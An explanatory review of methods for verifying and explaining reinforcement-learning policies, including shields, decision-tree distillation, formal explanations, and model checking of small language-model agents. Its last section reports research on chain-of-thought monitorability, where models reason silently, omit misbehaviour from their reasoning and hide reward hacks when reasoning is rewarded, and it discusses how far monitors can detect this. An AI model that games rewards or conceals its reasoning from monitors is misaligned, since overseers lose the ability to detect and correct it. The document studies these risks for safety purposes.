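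1. A tree for states, built in advance, shows that the state is critical because the obstacle is between 3 and 10 metres away.
2. A tree for actions, built on request, shows that only braking is allowed at less than 5 metres.
3. A tree of consequences shows that keeping the speed would take the vehicle to position 5, from where it would hit the obstacle within two steps even if it braked.

When outcomes are uncertain, the tree of consequences is built by adding the most likely runs that end badly until their combined probability exceeds the threshold. In a grid world called Frozen Lake, every move had a 5 percent chance of slipping in another direction, and the threshold was 0.075. The shield blocked a move north from one square, and the tree showed runs into a hole with a combined probability of 0.08.

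Rieder and colleagues measured how much smaller the trees were than the original shields. The last three columns give the number of nodes:

| Task | Entries in the shield's table | One tree for everything | Tree for states | Trees for actions (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, 2 lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Motorway, 2 lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Motorway, 3 lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
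| Motorway, 3 lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Taxiing aircraft | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
| Taxiing aircraft, slippery ground | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

The paper's appendix gives slightly different sizes for the largest case, with just under 70 nodes in the tree for states and an average of 36 in the trees for actions. Splitting the explanation into levels helps most when the car can change its speed, because a single tree is already small when the speed is fixed. Some trees are also larger than average, including one tree for actions with 81 nodes in the two-lane case with variable speed.

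The tree for states classifies every state in the model correctly, so this simplification introduces no errors. Its size depends on the features it can test. The designers supplied some useful ones, such as the distance to the nearest hole or the gap that would remain if the car braked. They say that one more feature would greatly shrink the largest tree, but defining it would take detailed knowledge of the task.

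Rieder and colleagues measured how explainable a shield is by counting nodes and had not yet run a user study. An operator needs to follow only one path through each tree, so even 57 nodes may be manageable. The trees explain why the shield blocks an action, but not why the agent prefers one of the remaining actions.

### Hidden states, other agents and fairness

A shield depends on information about the agent's current state. If the corridor robot can't detect whether the floor is wet, a shield that permits no risk can allow the short route only if that route is safe on both wet and dry floors. According to Könighofer and colleagues, computing the best policy under such uncertainty is hard or even impossible in general. Researchers therefore build cautious shields that may also block some safe actions.

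Researchers have built two kinds of shield for systems with several agents. One central shield can check all the agents' actions together, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of agents. Alternatively, each agent can have its own shield, but these shields need compatible rules. Otherwise, two robots that meet in a narrow corridor may each expect the other to give way.

Rieder and colleagues note that shields can also enforce fairness, citing 2025 work by Cano, Henzinger and colleagues on biased decision makers. Fairness rules often apply to many decisions together. Suppose a lender has 50 applicants from each of two groups, and the approval rates may differ by at most 10 percentage points. It has approved 30 of the 50 in the first group but only 10 of the first 35 in the second. The second group needs at least 25 approvals, so a shield that steps in now must approve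 all 15 remaining applicants, whether or not they can repay, while one that stepped in earlier could have been more selective.

### When the model is wrong

The threshold for the motorway shields was 0, so the shielded car should never have crashed. In the largest case it still crashed a few times during training, because the model didn't match the simulator exactly.

A shield may stop protecting the agent if the environment does something that the model rules out. Alshiekh and colleagues build their shields so that the agent counts as having won once this happens. If the water level jumped by more than the model permits, their shield would allow every action from then on. An engineer could instead use the mismatch to trigger an alarm or an emergency stop.

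Developers can learn the missing model, as Jansen and colleagues did for the ghosts. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also concerns shields based on learned models. When the model is learned, a guarantee about the real environment requires a bound on the model's errors. Such bounds can be too loose to be useful, as they were for Delgrange and colleagues' latent models.

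The specification can be wrong or incomplete too. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can keep the agent out of states marked as collisions, but can't ensure that a vision system recognises an object in the agent's way. A shield against falls also doesn't make the corridor robot reach its goal, since a robot that never moves is safe. Shields can help with goals indirectly, for example by stopping a drone from using up the battery it needs to reach its destination.

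Continuous environments are harder still. One approach divides each variable into ranges and treats each combination of ranges as one state. With ten ranges per variable, nine variables give a billion states. Könighofer and colleagues say current methods can handle billions of states, but the two-legged walker, with 24 variables, would have 10²⁴. Using fewer, wider ranges makes the shield more cautious, because the shield can allow an action only if it is acceptable everywhere within the range.

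Other methods avoid the grid by using zonotopes or barrier functions. Engineers also use simpler forms of run-time assurance, which means monitoring a system in operation and intervening when necessary. In a simplex architecture, for example, a trusted backup controller takes over from the learned one when the system is about to leave the safe region. The backup doesn't have to perform the task well, but engineers must prove that it can keep the system safe whatever state the system is in when it takes over.

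Researchers first tested shielded RL in computer games and, according to Könighofer and colleagues, have only recently begun to apply it to robotics and autonomous driving.

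## Does a proof hold for the same policy that the explanation describes?

A decision tree can reproduce a shield exactly, but it usually only approximates a neural network. Developers who want both a proof and an explanation can copy the network into a tree, prove that the tree is safe and give people the tree to read. But the network still chooses the actions, and the proof and explanation describe only the tree.

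### From 99 percent per step to 13 percent per episode

Suppose the tree and the network agree on 99 percent of decisions, and an episode lasts 200 steps. If disagreements were independent of each other, the two would agree throughout an episode with a probability of only

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13.

In the other 87 percent of episodes, the network would take at least one action that the proof doesn't cover. For the network and the verified policy to agree throughout 99 percent of episodes, they would have to agree on 99.995 percent of decisions.

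Real disagreements are not independent, because they tend to occur in similar states and an agent often stays among similar states for a while. With 99 percent agreement, an episode contains two disagreements on average. If these came in runs of 20, at most one episode in ten would contain any, but those might be the episodes in which the robot gets close to an edge. A disagreement can also take the network to states that the tree would never have reached, where the two may agree less often.

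The agreement rate also does not measure how much a disagreement matters. Gross's taxi network chose a good action in nearly every state but could never meet its safety requirement.

Developers can avoid the problem by running the copy instead of the network. They can also prove a limit on how much the difference between the two matters, or verify the network itself and explain it with methods that come with their own proof.

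### Running the copy

If the tree chooses the actions, the proof applies to the policy that people read. VIPER's trees were meant to be used this way. But a tree copied from a network may perform worse than the network, or differ from it in ways that the specification doesn't cover. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) copied a pole-balancing network into a tree, which kept the pole up for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 episodes.

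However, the tree in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* can apply only a few fixed levels of force. It switches rapidly between them and the pole swings back and forth, while the network makes small, smooth corrections. A proof that the pole stays up would be valid for the tree, but the switching might wear out a motor.

### Verifying a team of drones through trees

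In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) used copies of the networks for the proof, although they were interested in the originals. The original networks control drones that search for three targets on a 20 × 20 grid within 200 steps. The drones send each other messages from a list of 128 codes, so each drone's actions depend on what the others send.

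The researchers recorded 100,000 state-action pairs from 1,000 episodes and trained a tree for each drone. At a depth of 15, each tree had about 1,800 internal nodes and matched its network in 97.9 percent of 20,000 new cases. This level of agreement required 50 hand-designed features, such as the distance to the nearest target. With only the drones' 14 raw inputs, agreement was 78.2 percent.

They then translated the trees into a model for PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. The model sometimes replaces a tree's action with a random one, to allow for the tree's errors. To avoid modelling all five drones at once, they analysed two at a time and made the others move at random, following statistics from another 1,000 recordings. The risk of any collision is at most the sum of the risks for all ten pairs.

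They checked 18 properties: five about safety, six about progress and seven about cooperation. Sixteen held, including all five about safety. The researchers then tested the original networks in 10,000 simulated episodes and reported six of the properties:

| Property | Required | Model of the trees | Networks in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones collide | At most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| A drone crosses the boundary | At most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
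| Drones keep their distance | At least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| They capture at least one target | At least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| They capture all targets | At least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |
| They coordinate a capture | At least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% |

The two sets of results are close, especially for safety, but the last column comes from tests and proves nothing about the networks. Farooq and Iqbal also give a worst-case bound. If the copy's risk is p, the disagreement rate is ε and an episode has H steps, the network's risk is at most

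p + Hε.

For collisions this is 0.003 + 200 × 0.021 ≈ 4.2, which is too large to rule anything out. The researchers acknowledge this and rely on the simulations instead. But the networks' collision rate in those simulations, measured without any trees, is 0.2 percent, give or take 0.09 percentage points, so the trees add little to what we know about the networks' collision risk.

Some of the paper's other figures are inconsistent. For seven drones, the paper estimates that statistical errors could raise the collision risk by as much as 1.68 percentage points. It describes the total as well below the 1 percent limit, but the total exceeds that limit. The paper also lists, among the properties that held, a probability of at least 70 percent of capturing at least three targets. There are only three targets, so this contradicts the 43.8 percent probability of capturing all of them.

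The disagreements between trees and networks were clustered. The drone had at least three others within communication range in 68 percent of them, and another drone within two cells in only 7 percent. The researchers think this explains why the safety results transferred so well. But the disagreement rate near a collision also depends on how common such states are. If another drone is within two cells in 20 percent of all states, the disagreement rate in those states is 0.7 percent. If this happens in only 1 percent of all states, the rate is about 15 percent.

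### Can anyone read 1,800 nodes?

A person can follow a single decision through one of these trees in at most 15 tests, but would have to go through about 9,000 tests to read the policies of all five drones.

Farooq and Iqbal treat the full trees mainly as something for a computer to verify. For human auditors, they suggest extracting subtrees of 8 to 15 nodes that lead to collision-prone leaves. Such a subtree could show why a tree steers one drone towards another, but they don't report trying this with auditors. They also report which features the trees test most often. Distance to the nearest target accounts for 18 percent of the tests and the number of drones in range for 12 percent. Like a saliency map, these percentages show which information matters but not how it affects the action.

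Smaller trees are easier to read but agree less with the network. At a depth of 10, agreement fell to 91.2 percent. At a depth of 20, it rose only to 98.3 percent, with about 4,200 nodes per tree. The network's design affected agreement more than tree depth did. Drones that exchanged continuous signals instead of codes did almost as well at the task, but agreement was only about 85 to 86 percent. Choosing a suitable design before training can therefore make a network easier to copy.

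### Simplifying in a safe direction

A proof that a simpler network meets a specification can also apply to the original network if any violation possible in the original is also possible in the simpler one. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) describes such a proof as having two parts. One shows that the specification holds for the simpler network, and the other shows that the simpler network over-approximates the original.

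Suppose the corridor robot acts safely whenever a margin computed by its network is positive. If a smaller network's margin is always positive and never larger than the original's, the original's margin must be positive too. The two networks don't need to agree closely, and their margins may differ for every input. But a developer has to prove for every input that the smaller network's margin is no larger than the original's, whereas they can measure agreement on a sample. The smaller network may also be no easier for people to read.

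Another way to simplify a network is to delete individual weights. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) proves that this cannot worsen certain bounds on a policy's robustness to disturbed observations. On three simulated robots, certified robustness rose by up to 25 percent while the policies kept at least 95 percent of their performance. But these bounds only limit the effect of disturbances, so a robust policy can still be unsafe.

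### Features that provably fix the action

Developers can avoid copies altogether by verifying the network and using the same verifier to explain it. A formal explanation is a set of input features that is sufficient for the action. As long as these features keep their current values, the network chooses the same action, whatever the values of the others. If v is the current input and N(x) is the action for input x, a set E is sufficient if

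N(x) = N(v) for every x with xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in E.

Suppose the corridor robot has three yes-or-no inputs: whether the floor is dry (d), whether the light is on (l) and whether there is a handrail (r). It takes the short route if

2d + l + r ≥ 2.

When all three features are 1, the dry floor is sufficient by itself, and the light and the handrail are sufficient together. Both sets are minimal, because removing any feature from either breaks the guarantee. The dry floor is the smallest sufficient set.

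To find a minimal set, a program starts with all the features and tries to drop them one at a time. For each one, a verifier searches for an input that matches the remaining features but leads to a different action. If there is none, the program drops the feature. The result depends on the order in which the program tries the features. If it tries the dry floor first, it drops that feature and keeps the light and the handrail.

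A program can find the smallest set by looking for combinations of features that can change the action when they change together. Here the combinations are the floor with the light and the floor with the handrail. A sufficient set must contain at least one feature from each combination, and the smallest such set contains only the dry floor.

Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2023) extended this to several steps in *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems*, looking for the fewest feature values that force every action in a run. Explaining each step separately gives a valid but needlessly long answer, because some values carry over from one step to the next. If the target stays in one place, for example, fixing its position once is enough.

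The experiments used a grid world with eight inputs per step and TurtleBot, a wheeled robot with nine. In the grid world, explanations contained 35 input values on average when the program treated the steps separately, and 7 when it took the links between steps into account. For TurtleBot, the averages were 17 and 5. The shorter explanations took longer to compute, averaging 39 seconds in the grid world and 267 for TurtleBot. In one grid-world run of eight steps, 5 of the 64 input values forced the agent to follow the whole path.

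The researchers also tested LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that estimate how much each feature influences an output. Each method could select as many features as the formal explanation contained. For single steps, its selection was sufficient in only 2 to 23 percent of cases, depending on the method and task, and for runs of seven or more steps it was never sufficient. Neither method guarantees that its top features determine the action, but users may easily assume so.

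The networks in these experiments had only two layers of 8 or 32 units. The proofs for several steps also depend on hand-written rules for how one state leads to the next. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) finds such explanations using simplified versions of a network, and lets the other features change only within a limited distance. It deals with classifiers rather than RL policies.

A sufficient set doesn't show whether the action is good. The dry floor may provably make the robot take the short route, but the robot still falls on one trip in twenty. Showing that the action is safe takes a separate proof, though both proofs can be about the same network.

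### Removing a feature and checking again

*Safety-Oriented Pruning and Interpretation of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) uses model checking to find which inputs matter for a particular requirement. Its method, VERINTER, calculates the probability that the network meets the requirement, then deletes some of the network's connections and repeats the calculation. If it deletes every connection from one input, the change in probability indicates how much the requirement depends on that input.

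| Task and requirement | Input removed | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi: complete two jobs | Passenger's x-coordinate | 1 | 1 |
| Freeway: cross the road | One position input | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Avoidance: no collision | x-coordinate | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Stock market: no bankruptcy | Selling price | 1 | 1 |

Both probabilities are exact for the given model, but the second is for a network with an input's connections deleted. Deleting them has the same effect as always setting the input to zero. If an x-coordinate of zero means the left edge, the altered network acts as if the agent were always there. This false position may cause some of the extra collisions. An input can also seem unimportant because another input carries the same information.

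In *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2025) used model checking to find the states that a taxi passes through when it is certain to complete one job (12 states) or two jobs (206 states). For each set of states, they drew a graph that links the policy network's units according to how strongly their activations correlate. They then used the PageRank algorithm to find units with strong links to other important units.

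For two jobs, the top-ranked inputs were the passenger's destination and the number of jobs completed. When the researchers removed these inputs, the probability of completing both jobs fell from 1 to 0.25, the value expected if the taxi picked one of four destinations at random. For one job, removing the three top-ranked inputs reduced the probability from 1 to 0. These tests support the ranking, but the researchers don't report removing low-ranked inputs for comparison. Correlations based on only 12 states are also weak evidence about how a network works.

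Explanations can reveal weaknesses that a proof misses. In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) studied a network that chooses doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs, using a 717-state model built from about 17,000 patient records. The probability of survival under the network's policy was 0.8751, the highest any policy can achieve in this model. But when Gross removed the network's inputs one at a time, the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours mattered far more than any other input. It also ranked first in 93.4 percent of states in a second test.

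Gross suspects that the network learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. Model checking can't detect this, because any rule that picks the right dose in all 717 states has the same survival probability. Each state in the model always has the same 47 measurements, so the network may use the last dose to tell the states apart. It might then choose the wrong treatment for a real patient whose last dose was unusual.

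### Explaining risk without a proof

*xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2025) combines explanation and safety without formal proof. It summarises a policy as a graph in which each node is a group of similar states and each arrow is an action. Each node also shows two learned estimates, one of future reward and one of the future cost of safety violations.

A developer can use the graph to find risky groups of states and force the agent to take harmful actions there. In a navigation task, forcing harmful actions in half of the chosen states reduced the agent's safety score by about 72 percent. The developer can then protect the agent with a shield.

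The graph correctly predicted only 63.4 percent of the original agent's actions, and 32 to 34 percent of the actions of agents with added protection. Even at 63.4 percent, the chance of ten correct predictions in a row would be about 1 percent if errors were independent.

In a study with 270 participants, those who saw the full graph answered 77.4 percent of questions about protected agents correctly, compared with 73.7 percent for those who saw a graph without the risk and reward estimates. Both groups scored 60.4 percent on questions about unprotected agents under attack, so the estimates didn't help with the agents that most needed fixing. The shield relies on the same risk estimates as the graph, so if they are wrong, a dangerous state may look safe to the developer and also go unprotected.

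## Which of these methods work on language models trained by reinforcement learning?

Many of the methods that work on policies like the sepsis network assume a short list of inputs, a short list of actions and a clear definition of failure. The sepsis network reads 47 measurements and chooses from a fixed set of doses, whereas a large language model trained with RL reads text of varying length and can write almost anything in reply.

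### Text as a decision process

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In RL terms, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token and the model is the policy. The next state is the old text plus the new token, unless a user or a program replies. The reward usually comes once, at the end of the response.

In RL from human feedback (RLHF), people see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a second network, the reward model r, to predict these choices:

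P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where x is the prompt and σ is the same squeezing function that probes use. If the two responses score 2 and 1, the predicted chance that people prefer the first is 73 percent. RL then adjusts the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the version it started as.

When a program can check a model's answer, as in mathematics, developers can use the result as the reward. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes the usual method.

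Developers first train the model to imitate long worked solutions and then apply RL with these automatic checks. Many real tasks have no such check, and those that exist can be incomplete. A model trained to write code that passes ten tests may learn to pass only those ten, much as the boat learned to collect points without racing.

### Is the written reasoning the real reasoning?

Models trained this way usually write a chain of thought before they answer. Unlike a saliency map or a copied tree, this text can affect what the model does next, because the model takes it as input when generating later tokens. But each token also depends on many activations that never appear in the text, so a chain of thought can look like an explanation of a decision without showing how the model reached it. For example, a language model steering the corridor robot might write "short route 7.5, long route 6"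 and use those numbers to choose the short route, or it might choose the short route without using them and write them anyway.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) separates two properties that people can judge by reading a chain of thought. Legibility means that a person can follow the text, and coverage means that it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Neither establishes that the text is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model actually reached its answer.

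The reasoning is often still informative. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, a monitor that reads it can detect misbehaviour far better than one that sees only actions and outputs. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues), the paper behind that page, tests whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning if a change to the input affected the answer, how the model solved the task, and whether the output has a property of interest. Longer reasoning was generally more informative, and RL at the scale of the time did not clearly make reasoning less informative.

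Later results are less encouraging. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied how pretraining, network design, RL and model-generated training data affect two abilities. The first is solving problems without writing any reasoning. If a model can do this, the text it writes may not show how it reached its answer. The second is controlling what its written reasoning contains when told to. Better pretraining and some changes to network design improved the first ability, while RL and model-generated data could increase the second. Earlier OpenAI tests on open-weight models had found that control decreased with more training after pretraining, so the effect of RL seems to depend on the model or the kind of training.

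Wang and colleagues measure the quality of pretraining by perplexity. Its logarithm is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the token that came next. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) examined this logarithm for 13 OpenAI models, measured on the company's own code. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. If the logarithms are natural, the typical probability of the correct token rose by about 2 percent a year at first and then by about 17 percent a year. If the link to silent reasoning holds, written reasoning could become less necessary quite quickly.

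The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models the limit was about 6 minutes.

A model that can work silently may still write down its reasoning, and Wang and colleagues call their two measures imperfect. But more direct tests also show a decline. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's documentation, which reports that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did.

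### When the reward depends on the reasoning

Developers could try to improve the reasoning by rewarding it, but this can make it less honest. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that even a reward for good-looking answers may affect the reasoning, because the same weights produce both.

Google measured the effect in a small training run in which the reward depended partly on the model's reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. Signs of reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task properly) rose by 26 percent during training, while words related to hacking became 61 percent rarer. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the reward, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, which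 suggests that including the reasoning in the reward caused the change.

Small amounts of such pressure may have little effect. OpenAI accidentally let graders see the reasoning of some recent models during RL, but found no clear loss of information in its analysis. Redwood Research, an outside reviewer, mostly agreed with the analysis.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) tries a different reward, which encourages the reasoning to retain as much information as possible about the model's output. Training with this reward restored much of what a monitor could detect in models whose reasoning had been deliberately degraded. It also helped monitors predict the behaviour of ordinary models on three benchmarks. Reasoning that predicts the output well is useful to a monitor, but it could still describe a different process from the one the network used to produce that output.

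### Tracing a bad answer to its training data

Another way to explain an answer is to find the training examples behind it. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) start from a bad response and search for the human comparisons that gave it a high reward.

They describe each response by a list of features φ, taken from the last layer of the reward model before the score. Each comparison then becomes a difference, the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one. The method tries to write the bad response as a weighted average of such differences:

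φ(x, y) = Σ ωᵢ (φ(xᵢ, preferred) − φ(xᵢ, rejected)),

where the weights ωᵢ are at least 0 and add up to 1. Suppose there are just two features, length and flattery. In one comparison people preferred an answer that was 2 units longer, and in another they preferred one that was 2 units more flattering. A response with 1 unit of each is half of the first difference plus half of the second, so the method would name those two comparisons.

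If no weighted average of the comparisons matches exactly, the method uses the closest one as its target. It then adds comparisons in order of distance until some weighted average of them matches. The proven upper bound on its running time grows as N^4.5 for N comparisons, which is about 10²¹ for the roughly 45,000 in the dialogue experiment. In practice, the method selects only a small share of them.

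To repair the model, Liu and colleagues reverse the training of the reward model on the selected comparisons. They then retrain the language model on the prompts that went wrong and penalise changes to its answers on the others. They applied this to models trained with two RL algorithms, PPO and ReMax. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each model's responses to those of the model before RL:

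| Task and model | PPO | PPO, repaired | ReMax | ReMax, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, OPT 1.3B | 68.0% | 78.5% | 66.9% | 76.1% |
| Dialogue, Pythia 2.8B | 67.5% | 76.5% | 66.8% | 80.1% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 70.4% | 79.2% | 71.2% | 80.4% |
| Summaries, Llama 2 7B | 68.4% | 72.5% | 67.9% | 78.1% |

The repaired models beat the originals 69 to 81 percent of the time on the prompts where the originals had gone wrong. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanations are correct. But the repaired models also had extra training on exactly those prompts, which might have improved their responses regardless of which comparisons the method selected. Unlearning the same number of randomly chosen comparisons would be a more direct test.

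The method also assumes that the model gave a bad response because that response had a high reward. But RL doesn't always find the highest reward, and the penalty for change keeps the model close to its starting version. Some bad responses may therefore come from earlier training, and no human comparison would explain them.

### Why attention is hard to bound

Exact verifiers for ReLU networks depend on the network becoming linear once we fix what each ReLU does. Language models are transformers, which also use attention to combine information from different positions in the text. In a simple case, attention computes

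w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …,

where vⱼ is a value calculated from token j, and the weights wⱼ come from applying softmax to a list of scores. The weights and the values both depend on the input, so the network multiplies one changing quantity by another. Splitting the problem into a finite number of cases does not make this linear.

A verifier can still calculate ranges, but they may be loose. Suppose two tokens both have a value of 1. The first has a score between −1 and 1, and the second a score of 0. The weights always add up to 1, so the output is always 1. A verifier that treats the weights separately gets a range of 0.27 to 0.73 for each weight and 0.54 to 1.46 for the output. Such errors can build up over many layers.

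Researchers have developed tighter bounds for transformers, mainly for classification. Marzari and colleagues list one transformer method in their comparison of tools, but it covers only single decisions, and they rate it as not ready for RL.

It is also hard to define the set of inputs that a proof should cover. A laser reading can be off by up to ε, but a small change to the numbers that represent the word "dry" usually gives numbers that don't represent any word. Two sentences with the same meaning can also differ in length, and a proof about inputs of 20 tokens doesn't cover inputs of 21. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ texts of 20 tokens, so a model checker can't list them all.

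### Language models as taxi drivers

Model checking can avoid the attention problem because it only needs to run the policy in each state. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) extends COOL-MC to language models. For each state, a program writes a prompt describing the task and the current situation, and another program extracts an action from the language model's answer. The tool adds the states that this action can lead to and repeats the process until it finds no new ones. The model checker Storm then calculates the probability of failure.

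They tested five small open models on three tasks and compared them with deep Q-networks:

| Policy | Taxi runs out of fuel | Walker on ice falls into water | Trader goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | No result in 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Deep Q-network | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

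The language models mostly did worse than the deep Q-networks, and some of their good results mean little. Mistral never fell into the water, but it could reach only four squares of the ice, and the shortest path to the goal has seven, so it could never arrive. These models are also far weaker than current ones, so the failure rates are better evidence about the models than about the method.

The checked systems had between 4 and 691 reachable states, and running the language models took most of the time. Llama needed about one second per state for the trading task. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, needed about 15 minutes per state for the ice task. At those speeds, checking the 27,856 states of the bridge problem would take about 8 hours with Llama and 290 days with DeepSeek-R1.

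The results are exact only for the combination of the model, the prompt and the program that reads the model's answers. Gross and colleagues fixed the random seed so that the same prompt always gave the same answer. A model that samples its answers may act differently each time, and the software they used did not provide the probabilities needed to account for this. Each prompt contained only the current state, so the results don't apply to an agent that remembers a conversation.

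A language model can also write a policy instead of acting as one. In the later work where language models set the weights of small networks, Gross found that the first network from each of 18 runs already achieved the best possible probability of meeting its requirement. Such networks can express exact rules. For a whole number f and a threshold c,

ReLU(f − c + 1) − ReLU(f − c)

is 1 if f is at least c and 0 otherwise, which is enough to test whether a taxi has 4 units of fuel. The proof covers the finished network, and nobody has to verify the language model that wrote it.

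### Guarantees around the model

Methods that need only recordings or repeated runs work on language models without changes. Developers can count failures, and detecting a rare one takes as many runs as it does for a robot. They can search logs of an agent's actions for suspicious sequences. If they have access to the activations, they can also use probes and interventions, although the results may be harder to interpret than in Sokoban.

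Model checking and shields based on an explicit model work on language models only for small, closed tasks such as the taxi task. Most other tasks lack a specification that even a perfect verifier could use. For example, "never recommend more than 4 grams a day" is fairly precise, but whether an answer breaks the rule "never mislead the patient" depends on what the patient already believes. A reward model can't replace the specification, because it is also a network and can be wrong.

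One option is to prove a property of the system around the language model instead of the model itself. Suppose an agent can request payments, and a short program rejects any payment above €50 and allows at most ten a day. The agent can then spend at most €500 a day through this program, whatever the model does. The proof covers a few lines of code and would still hold if the developer replaced the model.

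Someone still has to verify the surrounding system and decide what it should block. Marzari and colleagues say that certificates and shields in RL "shift rather than eliminate the verification burden". In the payment example, an engineer would also have to show that the agent has no other way to spend money, such as persuading an employee to make a transfer.

A short program can enforce a limit on payments, but it can't recognise every harmful email. Developers therefore often use a second language model to review an agent's actions, its reasoning or both, as *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) describes. This can stop some harmful actions, but the reviewer has no formal guarantee either, and it has less evidence to use as the agent's reasoning becomes less informative.
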